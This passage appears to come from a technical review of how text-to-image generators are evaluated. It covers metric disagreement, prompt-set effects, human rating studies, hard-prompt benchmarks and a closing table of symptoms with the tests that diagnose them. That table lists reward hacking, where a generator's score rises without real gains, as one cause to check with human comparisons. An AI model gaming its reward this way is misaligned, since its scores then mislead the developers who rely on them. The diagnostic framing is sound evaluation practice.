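The audit is much weaker evidence than the human study, though. The auditor was another model, and a lenient one would accept most of the pictures even if they were wrong. Without pictures that people had marked as wrong, we can't tell how lenient GPT-5.5 was. The audit also covered only rejections, so, as Mun and colleagues point out, 84% is not the share of good pictures that GenEval wrongly rejects. Calculating that share would require knowing how many good pictures it accepted. A better audit would give people a random sample of both accepted and rejected pictures, without telling them which was which.

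### Nine metrics and little agreement

Choosing a judge from another family creates another problem, because the families often disagree. In *JoLT*, published in August, Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues (2026) compared nine metrics for matching pictures to prompts. They had developed a method for making very large, densely detailed pictures, and they scored 1,600 pictures from that method, three rivals and several variants.

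The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was only 0.245. Two versions of DSG correlated at 0.88 and two versions of CLIPScore at 0.61, but no two metrics from different families correlated above 0.48. Differences in difficulty between prompts don't explain the low correlation, because the average was still 0.249 after the researchers removed each prompt's average.

Koroglu and colleagues conclude that the metrics measure substantially different things, but noise could also explain the low correlations between them. If two metrics each correlate with the truth at 0.5 and make unrelated errors, they correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Averaging four such metrics would raise the correlation with the truth to about 0.76, whereas averaging would make little sense if the metrics measured different things. Noise can't fully explain the results, because one metric, LMM4LMM,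 had almost no correlation with any of the others.

Human votes didn't establish which metric to trust. JoLT ranked last among the four methods on six of the seven metrics in the main comparison, including DSG and VQAScore. But people preferred JoLT's match to the prompt in 69% of comparisons with SEGA and 68% of those with ResDiT, and showed no clear preference between JoLT and DemoFusion. Koroglu and colleagues chose LMM4LMM as their main metric because, they say, it agreed best with these votes. Yet SEGA ranked first and DemoFusion last on average LMM4LMM score, which doesn't match people's preferences.

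The setting was unusual. The prompts were crowded with unrelated objects, the pictures were 4,096 pixels wide, and all the methods used the same generator. CLIP cuts off long prompts and shrinks every picture to 224 pixels, so small details disappear before it computes a score. The metrics would probably agree more on short prompts and ordinary pictures, but a developer who trains on long, detailed prompts shouldn't assume that two metrics will agree.

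### Prompt sets, rating questions and human studies

The choice of prompts can change which method scores higher. On GenEval 2, EPIC scored 71.5 and RAISE, another method that corrects its own images, scored 52.2. On 600 natural-language prompts from another benchmark, UniGenBench++, RAISE scored slightly higher (85.2 against 83.3), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. EPIC's big advantage was in counting, which GenEval 2 tests heavily.

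Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, studied the problem using more than 100,000 human annotations. They varied the prompts and used four rating templates, or ways of asking people about a picture. They tested metrics on three tasks: ranking generators, choosing between two pictures and scoring single pictures. One set of prompts or one template wasn't enough to draw stable conclusions, and a metric's performance could vary between settings. A claim that a metric agrees with people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which pictures they saw and what they were asked.

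The human studies in this section differ in exactly these ways.

| Study | What raters did | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, GenEval | Listed the objects they saw, then gave counts, colours, positions and an overall score | 6,000 annotations, 5 per image |
| Kamath and colleagues, GenEval | Answered yes or no on prompt match and on quality | 23,226 annotations, 3 per picture |
| Kamath and colleagues, GenEval 2 | Ticked each requirement on a checklist | 1 rater per picture |
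| Mun and colleagues, DrawBench | Chose the better of two pictures, or a tie, for quality and for prompt match | 2,400 comparisons, 3 per pair |
| Koroglu and colleagues | Chose the better of two pictures for detail, prompt match and appeal, with no ties | 2,700 choices |

A useful safeguard is to have raters list the objects in a picture before they read what should be in it. Checklists show which requirement failed. Comparing two pictures is quicker and can reveal small differences, but both pictures may be wrong.

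Raters can also let a picture's appeal influence their answer about the prompt. Kamath and colleagues needed only the answers about prompt match, but they also asked about quality to help raters separate the two. In the study by Koroglu and colleagues, JoLT scored almost the same on prompt match and appeal: 69% and 68% against SEGA, 49% and 46% against DemoFusion, and 68% and 71% against ResDiT. The raters may have given their general preference in answer to both questions.

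Raters in these studies judged the pictures against the prompt, so none of the studies tested whether the pictures matched everything the prompt's writer wanted. A rater who sees only "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" will accept a drawing, even if the writer wanted a photograph. Giving raters the list of requirements written before training fixes this. For a personal request, the person who made it can rate the pictures.

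Blind rating also needs enough prompts. For a choice between two pictures, the 95% margin of error is roughly 98/√n percentage points for n independent votes, so 100 votes give a margin of 10 points and 400 votes give 5. Three people's votes on the same pair aren't independent, so Mun and colleagues based their significance tests on prompts rather than individual ratings.

EPIC's results show why this step belongs in the procedure. EPIC raised the Soft-TIFA score on GenEval 2 from 34.2 to 71.5. On DrawBench, in blind comparisons with random left-right order, people thought its images matched the prompt better than the plain generator's 54% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. These results don't contradict each other, because the prompts were different and VQAScore also rose only modestly on DrawBench, from 0.856 to 0.896.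 But without human ratings of the GenEval 2 images, it is hard to say how much of the gain there people would notice.

### Leading generators on hard prompts

The best generators in late 2026 still fail most prompts that developers write to be hard. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 such prompts, each with constraints that a program can verify. One asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun, and another for 23 dice that add up to 131. A vision-language model first answers easy questions, such as whether there are dice in the picture, and a single "no" gives a score of zero. For most hard questions, the system then draws boxes or lines on the picture, checks that they fit, and calculates the answer from their coordinates. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which every constraint holds, while the relaxed score gives partial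 credit.

| System | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| FLUX.2 pro | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 |

GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws pictures by writing a web page, follows the prompts more accurately than any image generator tested, but its pictures are less attractive. Rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score, mainly because the language model did the reasoning in advance. On prompts that need a calculation, such as the one about dice, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. On spatial and 3D prompts it fell from 18.4 to 12.5, so a better description didn't help the generator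 arrange objects in space.

These percentages are a poor guide to how the systems handle everyday requests, because the prompts were chosen for difficulty. The systems also aren't all scored on the same tasks, because the program leaves out any task where it can't place its boxes and lines reliably. This can happen when a picture's text or objects are unrecognisable, so the omissions may favour weaker generators.

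Another benchmark, *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, May 2026), ranked 18 generators on quality, aesthetics, prompt match, real-world accuracy and creativity. GPT Image 2 came first, with 65.2 on English prompts, although Nano Banana Pro scores more than twice as high as GPT Image 2 on GenOlympiad's strict measure. The judge was a vision-language model trained on blind ratings by 80 professionals from art academies. The benchmark's developers also make Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, which they rank fifth. Even the best generators scored below 44 on physical logic, anatomy, animals and contact between objects. These are easy to leave off a list of requirements because people take them for granted.

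### From symptom to next test

When the checks disagree, how they disagree often suggests a cause. Most of the tests in the table take little effort, and a developer can run them before deciding whether to change the scorer, the training or the judge.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Score up, judge flat | Reward hacking, or a judge that has drifted or reached its ceiling | Have people compare old and new pictures for the prompts whose scores rose most |
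| Score and judge up, people see no difference | Errors that scorer and judge share, or a gain too small to notice | Add a judge of another type, and have people check single requirements |
| Benchmark rejects pictures that people accept | Benchmark drift | Have people rate a blind sample of both accepted and rejected pictures |
| Training prompts improve, held-out prompts don't | Training prompts that are too few or too similar | Test new combinations of familiar objects, then unfamiliar objects |
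| Repeated layouts | Mode collapse | Compare the distances between 20 pictures per prompt at several saved stages of training |
| Saturated colour | A preference reward model that favours vivid pictures, or very strong guidance | Reduce the saturation of the new pictures and score them again; a large drop points to the scorer |
| The same unrequested scenery | A critic's habit, or a scorer that favours such scenes | Count the feature in the critic's rewritten prompts and in the original generator's pictures |
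| Right objects, wrong relations | A scorer that treats the prompt as a bag of words | Score the same pictures for a prompt with the relation swapped; if the scores barely differ, replace the scorer |
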